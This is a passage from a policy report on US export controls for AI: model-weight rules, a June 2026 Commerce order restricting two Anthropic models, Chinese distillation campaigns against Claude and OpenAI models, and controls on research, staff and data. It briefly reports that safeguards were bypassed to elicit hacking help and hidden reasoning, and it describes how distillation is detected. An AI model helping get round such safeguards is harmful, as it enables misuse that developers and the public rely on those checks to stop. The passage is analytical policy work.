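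Violations would also be hard to detect. Smuggled chips leave invoices and customs records, and Nvidia's staff could walk through Megaspeed's data centers and count servers, but sending an encrypted copy of a model looks like any other large data transfer. If a stolen model appeared in public, its developer might recognize it from its answers, but a thief who used it privately could avoid being caught this way. Officials also can't easily check how many operations were used to train a model, so 4E091 depended on developers to classify their own models honestly.

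Chinese open models further weaken the case for the control. When BIS wrote the rule, it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It tied the control to the most capable open model from any country, so each strong release by a Chinese developer could have freed some American weights from control. That would have been sensible, since there is little point in restricting American weights when people can download comparable ones from a Chinese company. But the control would then have protected only the lead of closed American models over open Chinese ones, which is now a few months. Whether that lead justifies a worldwide license requirement depends on how fast AI is advancing, a question that also divides people over chip rentals. A ban on publishing American weights would be harder to defend, because foreign users could switch to Chinese models.

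A control like 4E091 would probably have worked best against large companies with lawyers, auditors and a need for more American chips. Tencent and its Japanese provider would have had reason to obey it, but it would have done much less to stop an intelligence service.

### The order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department went much further than the 2025 rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the American AI developer Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreigner could access its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*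 (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models.

Anthropic could not identify and block every foreign user at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On June 26, Lutnick allowed approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, he withdrew the controls on both models.

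| | ECCN 4E091 | Letter of June 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any unpublished model above the threshold | Two Anthropic models |
| Basis for selection | Number of training operations | Officials' view of the risk |
| Use over a network | Unrestricted | License required for foreigners |
| Foreign staff of American developers | Exempt | License required |
| Companies from partner countries | Exempt if they met security conditions | License required |
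| Period | January 2025 to November 2026, never enforced | 18 days in June 2026 |

The letter rested on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS can also tell a company that it needs a license because of a risk of diversion to military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern. But it notes that BIS had never before used the military intelligence provision, which applies to specific countries, to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

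Treating the use of a model over a network as an export also contradicted the advisory opinions that BIS had followed since 2009. Congress would probably not need the Remote Access Security Act to grant the department that power if the department already had it. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to.

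Lutnick ended the restrictions by withdrawing the letter, but he did not give up the legal theory behind them. The department could send a similar letter to another developer at any time, and the developer would have no published threshold to help predict it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead take a more orderly approach by identifying the technical features that make a model dangerous and publishing a temporary control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that have no permanent entry yet. All developers would then know which models the government was worried about. By early December, BIS had not published such a control.

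## Copying a model through its answers: distillation

A developer that can't get a model's weights can still distill the model by training another one on its answers. Apart from the 18 days in June 2026 when Commerce restricted two Anthropic models, American companies' own rules have been the main barrier to Chinese companies getting answers from American models.

### How it works

The stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. The developer collects a large number of prompts, such as programming problems or legal questions, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher displays. It then discards the bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works. Finally, it trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. At each step the student assigns some probability p to the teacher's next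 token, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −ln(p).

If the student gives that token a 10 percent chance, the loss is 2.3, and at 90 percent it is about 0.1. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

A company that distills its own model can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to tokens it didn't choose, so the student learns more from each answer. Outside customers usually see only the finished text. Besides training on that text, they can use the teacher to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The student may then find solutions the teacher never wrote.

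Distillation appeals to developers short of chips because they can reuse one expensive answer many times, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters. The news agency reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and its findings appear in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). One of those papers, from November 2024, shows that the dataset can be small. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights.

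### What the student learns

DeepSeek published a useful comparison in its January 2025 paper on R1. It started twice from the same Alibaba model, with 32 billion weights. In one case it used reinforcement learning alone, and the model solved 47 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. In the other it trained the model on some 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the score was 72.6 percent. The student had skipped most of the trial and error that R1 went through to find good ways of reasoning. (R1 was DeepSeek's own model, so nobody objected.)

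Distillation transfers knowledge much less well. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the imitators' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the imitators had barely improved on tests that the training examples hardly covered. They had copied ChatGPT's confident style, and the raters often missed their factual errors. A student model still has to get much of its knowledge from its original training on trillions of tokens, which takes far more chips than distillation.

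The distillation step itself takes very few. Suppose a developer has 13 million answers of 2,000 tokens each and trains a model with 72 billion weights on them once. By the formula BIS used for model weights, that takes

6 × 72 billion × 26 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 operations.

At 40 percent of their peak speed, 757 H100s would finish in about ten hours. A Chinese company can rent that many in one foreign data center without a license.

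### The campaigns

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out, according to the Taipei Times (2026). It told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning, and that R1's phrasing and structure resembled those of OpenAI's models. In a memo to the committee on February 12, 2026, it added that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. Tech Digest's *OpenAI alleges Chinese startup DeepSeek attempted to clone U.S. AI models* quotes OpenAI's claim in the memo that those employees wrote code to collect answers automatically.

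Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, in a letter described by Freifeld (2026) in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. By September it had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed three-quarters of the exchanges to Alibaba, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*.

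| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | More than 28.8 million | June 2026 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | September 2026 |

DeepSeek, the company American politicians mention most, accounts for less than 1 percent of the February total. Still, its 150,000 exchanges are 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai experiment, and the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out step-by-step reasoning and grade answers against a list of criteria, both of which are useful for training a reasoning model. It also asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably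 to train its own models to avoid such topics. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools.

Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of its Gemini models, and stressed that such attempts do not come only from China. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) lists Elon Musk's xAI among the companies that have accused Chinese developers of distillation.

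Chinese military researchers also use distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, some gathered by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, and found people at military institutions training small specialized models on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) notes that such models can run locally, without a large data center. For a military user, distillation has a clear advantage over ChatBIT's route because the teacher can be a closed model.

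### How good the evidence is

Anthropic says it identified the companies with "high confidence" from network addresses, technical details of the requests, and in some cases information from other firms that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and matched data in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax case is the most persuasive, because Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still running and could compare it with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

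Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, because Anthropic published its conclusions but not the logs. The totals are also less certain than the identities of the companies. The resellers they allegedly used mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and Anthropic has to separate the two. OpenAI's point about phrasing is weaker evidence, because the web contains a lot of text from ChatGPT and any model trained on the web will pick up some of its phrasing.

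In September, three US agencies issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It names the four companies in the table, along with StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also write that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that Commerce had restricted in June.

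The advisory's dates are inconsistent, however. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic released those two in August and September 2025, long after the first versions of V3 and R1, so DeepSeek could only have used them for later updates. The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. That may be true, but the list doesn't support it for the original V3.

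DeepSeek has answered part of the charge. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, the company stated that R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but that its base model had been trained on web pages containing AI-written text. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times the day after Anthropic's letter became public. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder." According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, Chinese regulators also defended the technique when US Commerce officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, saying they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual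 property but promising nothing specific.

### Why export law hardly reaches it

A distiller needs only to use the teacher model and collect its answers. BIS does not normally treat the use of a hosted model as an export or restrict ordinary answers. The student model's weights are usually Chinese from the start. Under the former export-control entry for model weights, distillation mattered only in determining which weights needed a license. As Osmonbekov (2026) writes in Fortune, export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation at scale.

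The remaining recourse is private law. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to develop competing models, so a distiller usually breaches a contract. But they would have no better prospects suing a company in Hangzhou than Meta had with ChatBIT, and the account may be in a reseller's name.

Copyright offers developers little protection against distillation. American law protects only works with a human author, which a model's answers generally lack, and OpenAI's terms give the customer any rights in them. A trade-secret claim has better prospects, because the law forbids obtaining secrets by deception and fake accounts are deceptive. But it is hard to call answers secret when the developer sells them to millions of people. The developer could more easily claim that the model's hidden reasoning is a secret. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model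 Theft Bill* (2026) says trade-secret law and the main federal hacking statute are probably insufficient against large campaigns with state links. Even the House committee, which discusses distillation in a chapter titled "What China Must Steal," concedes that existing law does not always cover some of the conduct described there.

The Entity List is the government's quickest option, since BIS needs no new law to use it. The committee wants BIS to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A listing would make it harder for them to buy many kinds of American goods and software, but it would not obviously stop them from querying Claude, for the same reason that the EAR don't cover the queries now. BIS listed Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, in January 2025, yet the three agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

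### What the companies do themselves

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Since September 2025 it has refused any customer that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or another excluded country. This is stricter than current export law for most goods, because BIS has suspended its own 50 percent rule. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company cites legal, regulatory and security risks as its reasons.

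A large resale market makes such refusals less effective. The House committee describes a wholesaler that supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million worth of model use a day, and another seller that advertises distillation as a purpose and counts Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu among its customers. Ordinary people also buy access on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where top listings for Claude show 50,000 transactions at a fraction of Anthropic's official price. So the bans have not made access expensive, and some Chinese companies that would have been identifiable as customers are now hidden behind other people's accounts.

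Anthropic therefore looks for suspicious patterns of use. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 per account, which would not stand out in a busy programmer's history. A campaign is easier to detect from similarities between accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on the same request, aimed at one narrow skill, with shared payment methods or coordinated timing. Anthropic has built programs to recognize these patterns, shares its findings with other developers and cloud providers, and checks applicants for university, start-up and security-research accounts more carefully. Still, one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed.

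The September figures don't show whether detection is working. Anthropic cannot count exchanges it doesn't detect, so a rise from 16 million exchanges to nearly 200 million could mean that the campaigns grew, that the company got better at finding them, or both.

Hiding the model's reasoning is a more direct defense, because distillers want the teacher's intermediate steps. Claude normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning, but Сизов reports that some campaigns got it to reveal the reasoning itself. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded in October 2026 with a feature that stops users from altering the earlier part of a conversation, and with stronger separation between its models. These defenses also restrict honest customers, who can no longer see exactly how the model reached an answer or edit the conversation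 history when they have good reason to.

The three agencies go further and recommend that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Anthropic was already working on something similar in February. But a university that runs the same test thousands of times could be mistaken for a distiller, and it would not know that its results had been spoiled.

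The best sign that the defenses have some effect comes from Z.AI, which had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The claim rests on a single unnamed source, but a company has little to gain from spreading that explanation.

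### Government action in 2026

Congress and the White House both acted in April. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. Republican Bill Huizenga's bill would have the government investigate the extraction of closed American models and publish a list of those responsible. BIS could put them on the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American property. The first names could appear within 210 days of enactment, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283* (2026).

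The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but thinks its definition of extraction is too broad, because it relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Companies write those terms themselves and change them often, so a developer could in effect widen federal sanctions by editing its terms. The House Select Committee's proposal to treat distillation as a controlled transfer of technology has the same weakness, since breaking the terms would be enough to meet its definition.

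In July the bill was still awaiting further action in the House. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The day after the committee's vote, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memorandum accusing foreign actors, mostly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) treats the memorandum and the bill as the beginnings of a policy. China replied that Washington should "discard prejudice" and stop suppressing Chinese technology, as quoted in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. The September advisory that followed gives companies non-binding advice.

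IAPS has also suggested using a 2022 law that allows sanctions for serious theft of trade secrets, which would again raise the question of whether a model's answers are secret. Zhou Zhou writes that BIS had not listed any company for distillation by mid-October. BIS listed an Alibaba subsidiary on November 23, but because of chips.

### How much of China's progress it explains

The three agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, and an official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Anthropic is slightly more cautious, saying that this progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It adds that people wrongly take the progress as proof that chip controls have failed.

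Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The practice is also common, and American laboratories routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers openly described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan did something similar in 2026 to teach a small model to coordinate programming agents. Publishing this work suggests that the researchers were not trying to hide it. Critics have also pointed to Anthropic's own use of other people's work, for which it agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion. Fortune (2026) mentions that settlement in its account of the February accusations.

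That last argument is about fairness and is little help in judging how much the student models learned. Nobody has published the obvious experiment of training one of these models with and without the American models' answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole.

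Distillation probably does more to explain why Chinese models follow American ones so closely and cheaply than why China can build strong models at all. DeepSeek's experiment with R1 suggests that distillation is more than a minor aid, at least for reasoning, and the campaigns targeted the skills in which American models had the clearest lead. But the Berkeley result suggests that a weak model gains little from it, so the Chinese developers must have trained good models first. DeepSeek still had to do the long training run for V3, which no number of answers from Claude would have replaced. The Shanghai researchers warned early that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

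Anthropic also argues that distillation makes chip controls more necessary, because distilling at scale takes advanced chips. Training the student model in the first place does require them, as does reinforcement learning with a teacher as the grader, but the ten-hour calculation suggests that simply training on a teacher's answers depends on them much less.

The coming year may provide better evidence, but it will be harder to interpret because the government restricted rented chips just as developers tightened access to their models. Z.AI's delay could now run into 2027 for either reason. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become a year or more if it loses its computing power abroad, regardless of its access to Claude. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports CNBC as suggesting that the gap between American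 and Chinese models may widen in 2027. If it does, both Commerce and Anthropic will have grounds to claim that their restrictions were responsible.

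## Published research and foreign researchers

Chinese developers used resellers and false accounts to collect Claude's answers in bulk, but anyone can read the papers that explain how language models work. The EAR exclude published information and fundamental research, which includes many results that scientists have not published yet. Neither exclusion covers an American AI company's secret methods, but the company can usually show them to a Chinese colleague without a license because the control list has no entry for them.

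### The directive of 1985

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was building weapons with the help of American science. According to Physics Today, the government used export regulations and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication had contributed little to this transfer.

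President Reagan cited the panel in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, issued on September 21, 1985. The directive calls for the results of fundamental research to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security requires secrecy, the agency funding the research should classify it, and should consider doing so before awarding the grant. The government may not restrict research it has left unclassified unless a statute provides otherwise.

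The directive covers only federally funded research, while private companies now pay for most work on the largest AI models. With few exceptions, such as nuclear weapons design, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. It therefore can't classify a training method that a company invented with its own money.

### How a project loses the exclusion

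The EAR's version is broader. Under BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the exclusion depends on whether the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so, not on who employs or funds them, so a company laboratory can qualify as well as a university.

A project loses the exclusion if the researchers accept certain restrictions. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* lists a sponsor's or the government's right to approve publication, and limits on the citizenship of the research team. Suppose a chip company pays a university to find ways to train models with less traffic between chips. The company may check the draft for its own secrets and briefly delay publication to protect a patent without affecting the exclusion. But if the contract lets it veto the paper, the results become subject to the EAR, although they qualify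 for the exclusion again once the veto expires.

The exclusion also covers only what comes out of the research. If the company lends the university a controlled chip design for the project, the design remains controlled.

### Two Chinese engineers in California

Research outside the exclusion can fall under the deemed export rule, even when nothing leaves the United States. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that showing or describing controlled technology to a foreigner in a demonstration, spoken briefing or site visit counts as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an engineer who was born in China and later became Canadian as Canadian. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule does not apply to green-card holders or people granted asylum. Employers who sponsor a foreign engineer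 for a work visa must state on the petition whether they need an export license.

Suppose one Chinese citizen on a work visa joins an American chip designer and another joins an American AI laboratory.

The first engineer starts work on a chip controlled under 3A090. The design files are controlled technology, so opening them counts as an export to China, called a deemed export. But *Regional stability* (eCFR, text as of June 2026) exempts deemed exports from the license requirements for AI chips. The November 2026 rule amended other parts of the same section, and BIS's summary of that rule mentions no change to this exemption. The engineer can therefore see the design of a chip that the company could not sell to China without a license.

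The company would need a license if it moved the engineer to a project on gate-all-around transistors, a newer type whose gate, the part that controls the current, surrounds the channel on every side. In September 2024, BIS restricted the technology for making chips with these transistors. Chinese employees hired by September 6 can keep working with it under a general license if their employer reports to BIS, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Deemed Export License Requirements and Reporting* (2024). A Chinese engineer hired later needs an individual license, but a French engineer does not.

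The second engineer reads the laboratory's training code, its unpublished methods and the weights of its best model. This also counts as an export to China, but these items are EAR99, so the laboratory normally needs no license. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, which also covered its foreign staff, was a brief exception.

The two cases differ more clearly if the engineers' employers want to send the same material abroad.

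| Material | Shown to a newly hired Chinese engineer in California | Emailed to an ordinary company in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Design of an AI chip in 3A090 | No license, because of the exemption | License |
| Gate-all-around technology | License | License |
| Unpublished training methods or model weights | No license | No license |
| Published paper | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

The difference exists because the control list describes chips and chipmaking in great detail but has no entry for methods of training language models.

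BIS and other agencies introduced the exemption for AI chips together with the first chip controls in October 2022. American chip companies employ many Chinese engineers, and without the exemption they would have needed licenses for staff already working on the restricted designs. The Commerce Department's inspector general later examined the exemption and concluded that BIS could do more to reduce the risk of unauthorized releases to China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS can better minimize risk of unauthorized releases to China report says*. An engineer who returns to China and explains the design to Huawei needs an export license to do so, but by then American officials have little power to prevent the disclosure.

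Where licenses are still required, they take time. In the US-China Business Council's survey of American companies, *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 35 percent complained about delays in deemed-export licenses.

### Source code as speech

Congress could extend export controls to AI research, but the First Amendment limits how far. The main cases on this limit concern encryption software, whose export the government once licensed much as it now licenses the export of chips.

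Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish it, and he sued. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. United States*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak. The majority found it unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and the system did not provide for prompt court review.

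The Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision that autumn to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before those judges ruled. The opinion is still influential but binds no court.

The ruling in *Junger v. Daley* lasted, but it gave code weaker protection. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Commerce told him he could freely export his textbook with the code printed in it but needed a license to export the same code in electronic form. The Bureau of Industry and Security still distinguishes between printed and electronic encryption code. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes a computer do things, so the court applied a less demanding test, which lets the government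 regulate what code does if it has a substantial reason and restricts no more speech than necessary. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed that test.

Both courts were considering text that a person had written and others could read. Nobody writes model weights or can follow an argument by reading them. They resemble object code in this way, and the *Bernstein* panel expressly gave no opinion on object code. A publisher could answer that releasing weights does communicate scientific information, because scientists study them directly to learn how models work. Even if a court agreed, *Junger* would leave the government room to regulate what the weights can do. A threshold based on training operations would help the government's case, because it doesn't depend on the opinions a model expresses.

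A paper that describes a training method in words and equations has much stronger protection. Requiring a license to publish one would be close to what the *Bernstein* panel rejected, and adding deadlines and court review would solve only part of the problem. Neither court case would do much to protect a private sale of secret weights to a company in Shanghai.

### What each side learned from the other

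DeepSeek's V3 depends on an idea that Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published in 2017 for language models, the mixture of experts. The designers divide much of the network into many small parts, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes

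6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

A published American method saved DeepSeek a great deal of the computing power that Washington was trying to deny it, though DeepSeek's engineers also improved the method considerably. If V3 had used all its weights for every token, training would have taken 18 times as many operations, or nearly three years on DeepSeek's cluster instead of 57 days. The real saving was less than this, because a conventional model of the same quality could have been smaller.

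DeepSeek published a method of its own in February 2024, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It simplifies a reinforcement learning method that OpenAI had published in 2017. OpenAI's method usually needs a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer the first should be expected to give. With GRPO, the model instead answers the same question several times, and the developer compares each answer with the rest of the group:

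advantage = (score of the answer − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely. The developer saves the memory and computing that the second model would have used.

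DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1. The French company Mistral then used a modified version to train its first reasoning model, Magistral, and Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used GRPO to train their own models.

### Joint papers and where researchers trained

American and Chinese researchers also work together directly. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2023* found that the number of AI papers they wrote together roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, when it was 2.5 times the number by British and Chinese researchers, the next most productive pair. But growth slowed to 2 percent in 2021. At NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences, WIRED counted 141 papers with authors from institutions in both countries, just under 3 percent of the total.

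The movement of people probably matters more. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied authors at the same conference, found that 47 percent of the top fifth of AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Among those working at American institutions, 38 percent had come from China and 37 percent from the United States. Most of the Chinese researchers seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025.

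Most of DeepSeek's researchers had not trained in the United States. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 authors of DeepSeek's papers. Of these, 111 had studied and worked only in China, while 49 had spent time at an American institution, most of them for about a year. Stricter visa rules would therefore have kept few of DeepSeek's researchers from learning what they needed.

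### Attempts to restrict collaboration

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the broadest proposal in January 2025, days after R1 alarmed Washington. His bill would ban AI imports from China and AI exports to it, and forbid Americans to do AI research with Chinese organizations. It went to committee and will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A House bill from March 2025 to end student visas for all Chinese citizens faces the same deadline.

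The SAFE Research Act came closer to becoming law. It would have denied federal science grants to researchers who had recently collaborated with institutions controlled by China or another foreign adversary, including on joint papers. The House added it to the annual defense bill in September 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December after universities and scientists objected.

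The administration has changed course on visas. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party ties or in critical fields. By August President Trump was saying that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use. The fee applied to workers of every nationality, initially for one year.

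In March 2026, NeurIPS, a privately run AI conference, announced that it could not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions and linked to a list much broader than the law required. Chinese researchers and their main scientific association threatened a boycott, and the organizers apologized and narrowed the rule within days.

### What restrictions would cost

Supporters of restrictions can point to real cases. In September 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP identified about 1,400 papers from the previous two years in which researchers with Pentagon funding had worked with Chinese partners. More than half involved organizations linked to China's defense industry. Taxpayers have little reason to fund joint work with a Chinese weapons laboratory, even if the results are unclassified. A co-author also learns things that never appear in the paper, such as which experiments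 failed.

But a ban on joint work would not stop anyone in China from reading the published results, and it could drive away people the United States wants to keep. In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative, which prosecuted some academics over undisclosed Chinese ties. Departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States then rose by 75 percent, according to researchers at Stanford, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The figure covers all of science, and some of the increase is due to better funding at Chinese universities. But Chinese researchers make up more than a third of the leading AI researchers at American institutions, so even a modest rise in departures could do more harm than the joint papers do.

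American researchers would also lose contact with Chinese researchers, some of whose methods they now use. Beijing could reduce that contact itself, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Unlike a ban on working with any Chinese university, restrictions on named military institutions would avoid most of these drawbacks.

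American laboratories have become more secretive, mainly to protect themselves from competitors. Export law rarely requires this secrecy. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, design and training method from its March 2023 report, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back important papers on generative AI for six months.

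## Training data: the Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data

No US rule controls training data as such, so Chinese developers can download much of what they need for free and buy some of the rest from American companies. The closest thing to an export control on data is the Justice Department's regulation on bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China and five other countries.

### What models learn from

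Developers first train a language model on trillions of tokens of text and code, most of it from public web pages. Many also license books, news archives and images. Developers then pay people to provide human feedback by writing sample answers and rating the model's answers.

Data companies also sell reinforcement learning environments for training agents, which are models that use software to carry out whole jobs. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes an environment as simulated software, a set of tasks to do in it, and verifiers that determine whether the model succeeded. A close copy of a workplace chat program costs about $300,000. For one set of tests, the American data company Mercor had 256 bankers, lawyers, consultants and other professionals spend five to ten days each building imaginary firms with internal files.

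| Training material | Export Administration Regulations | Justice Department's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages and open-source code | Outside, as published information | Outside |
| Human feedback and sample answers | Rarely controlled "technology" | Outside, unless they include sensitive personal data |
| Practice tasks for agents | Usually EAR99 | Outside, unless they include sensitive personal data |
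| Genetic, medical and location records | Not "technology" | Covered above set volumes |

Most datasets, such as a million customer-service conversations, are not "technology" under the EAR. But a jet-engine maker's unpublished test results or the design files for an AI chip could be, and calling them training data would not remove any license requirement. Technical data on weapons, such as missile drawings, falls under the State Department's separate arms regulations.

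A practice task can also contain controlled technology. For example, a task that teaches an agent to design advanced chips might include unpublished details that require a license to export to China. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), ChinaTalk raised similar concerns about cybersecurity and biology tasks but did not establish that vendors had sold such tasks to Chinese developers.

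### Who and what the Justice Department's rule covers

President Biden ordered the rule in February 2024, and the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) put it into effect on April 8, 2025. In *Data Security*, the department describes the program as "effectively export controls." The rule restricts transactions that give certain foreigners access to data, so it can apply even if the data stays on an American server.

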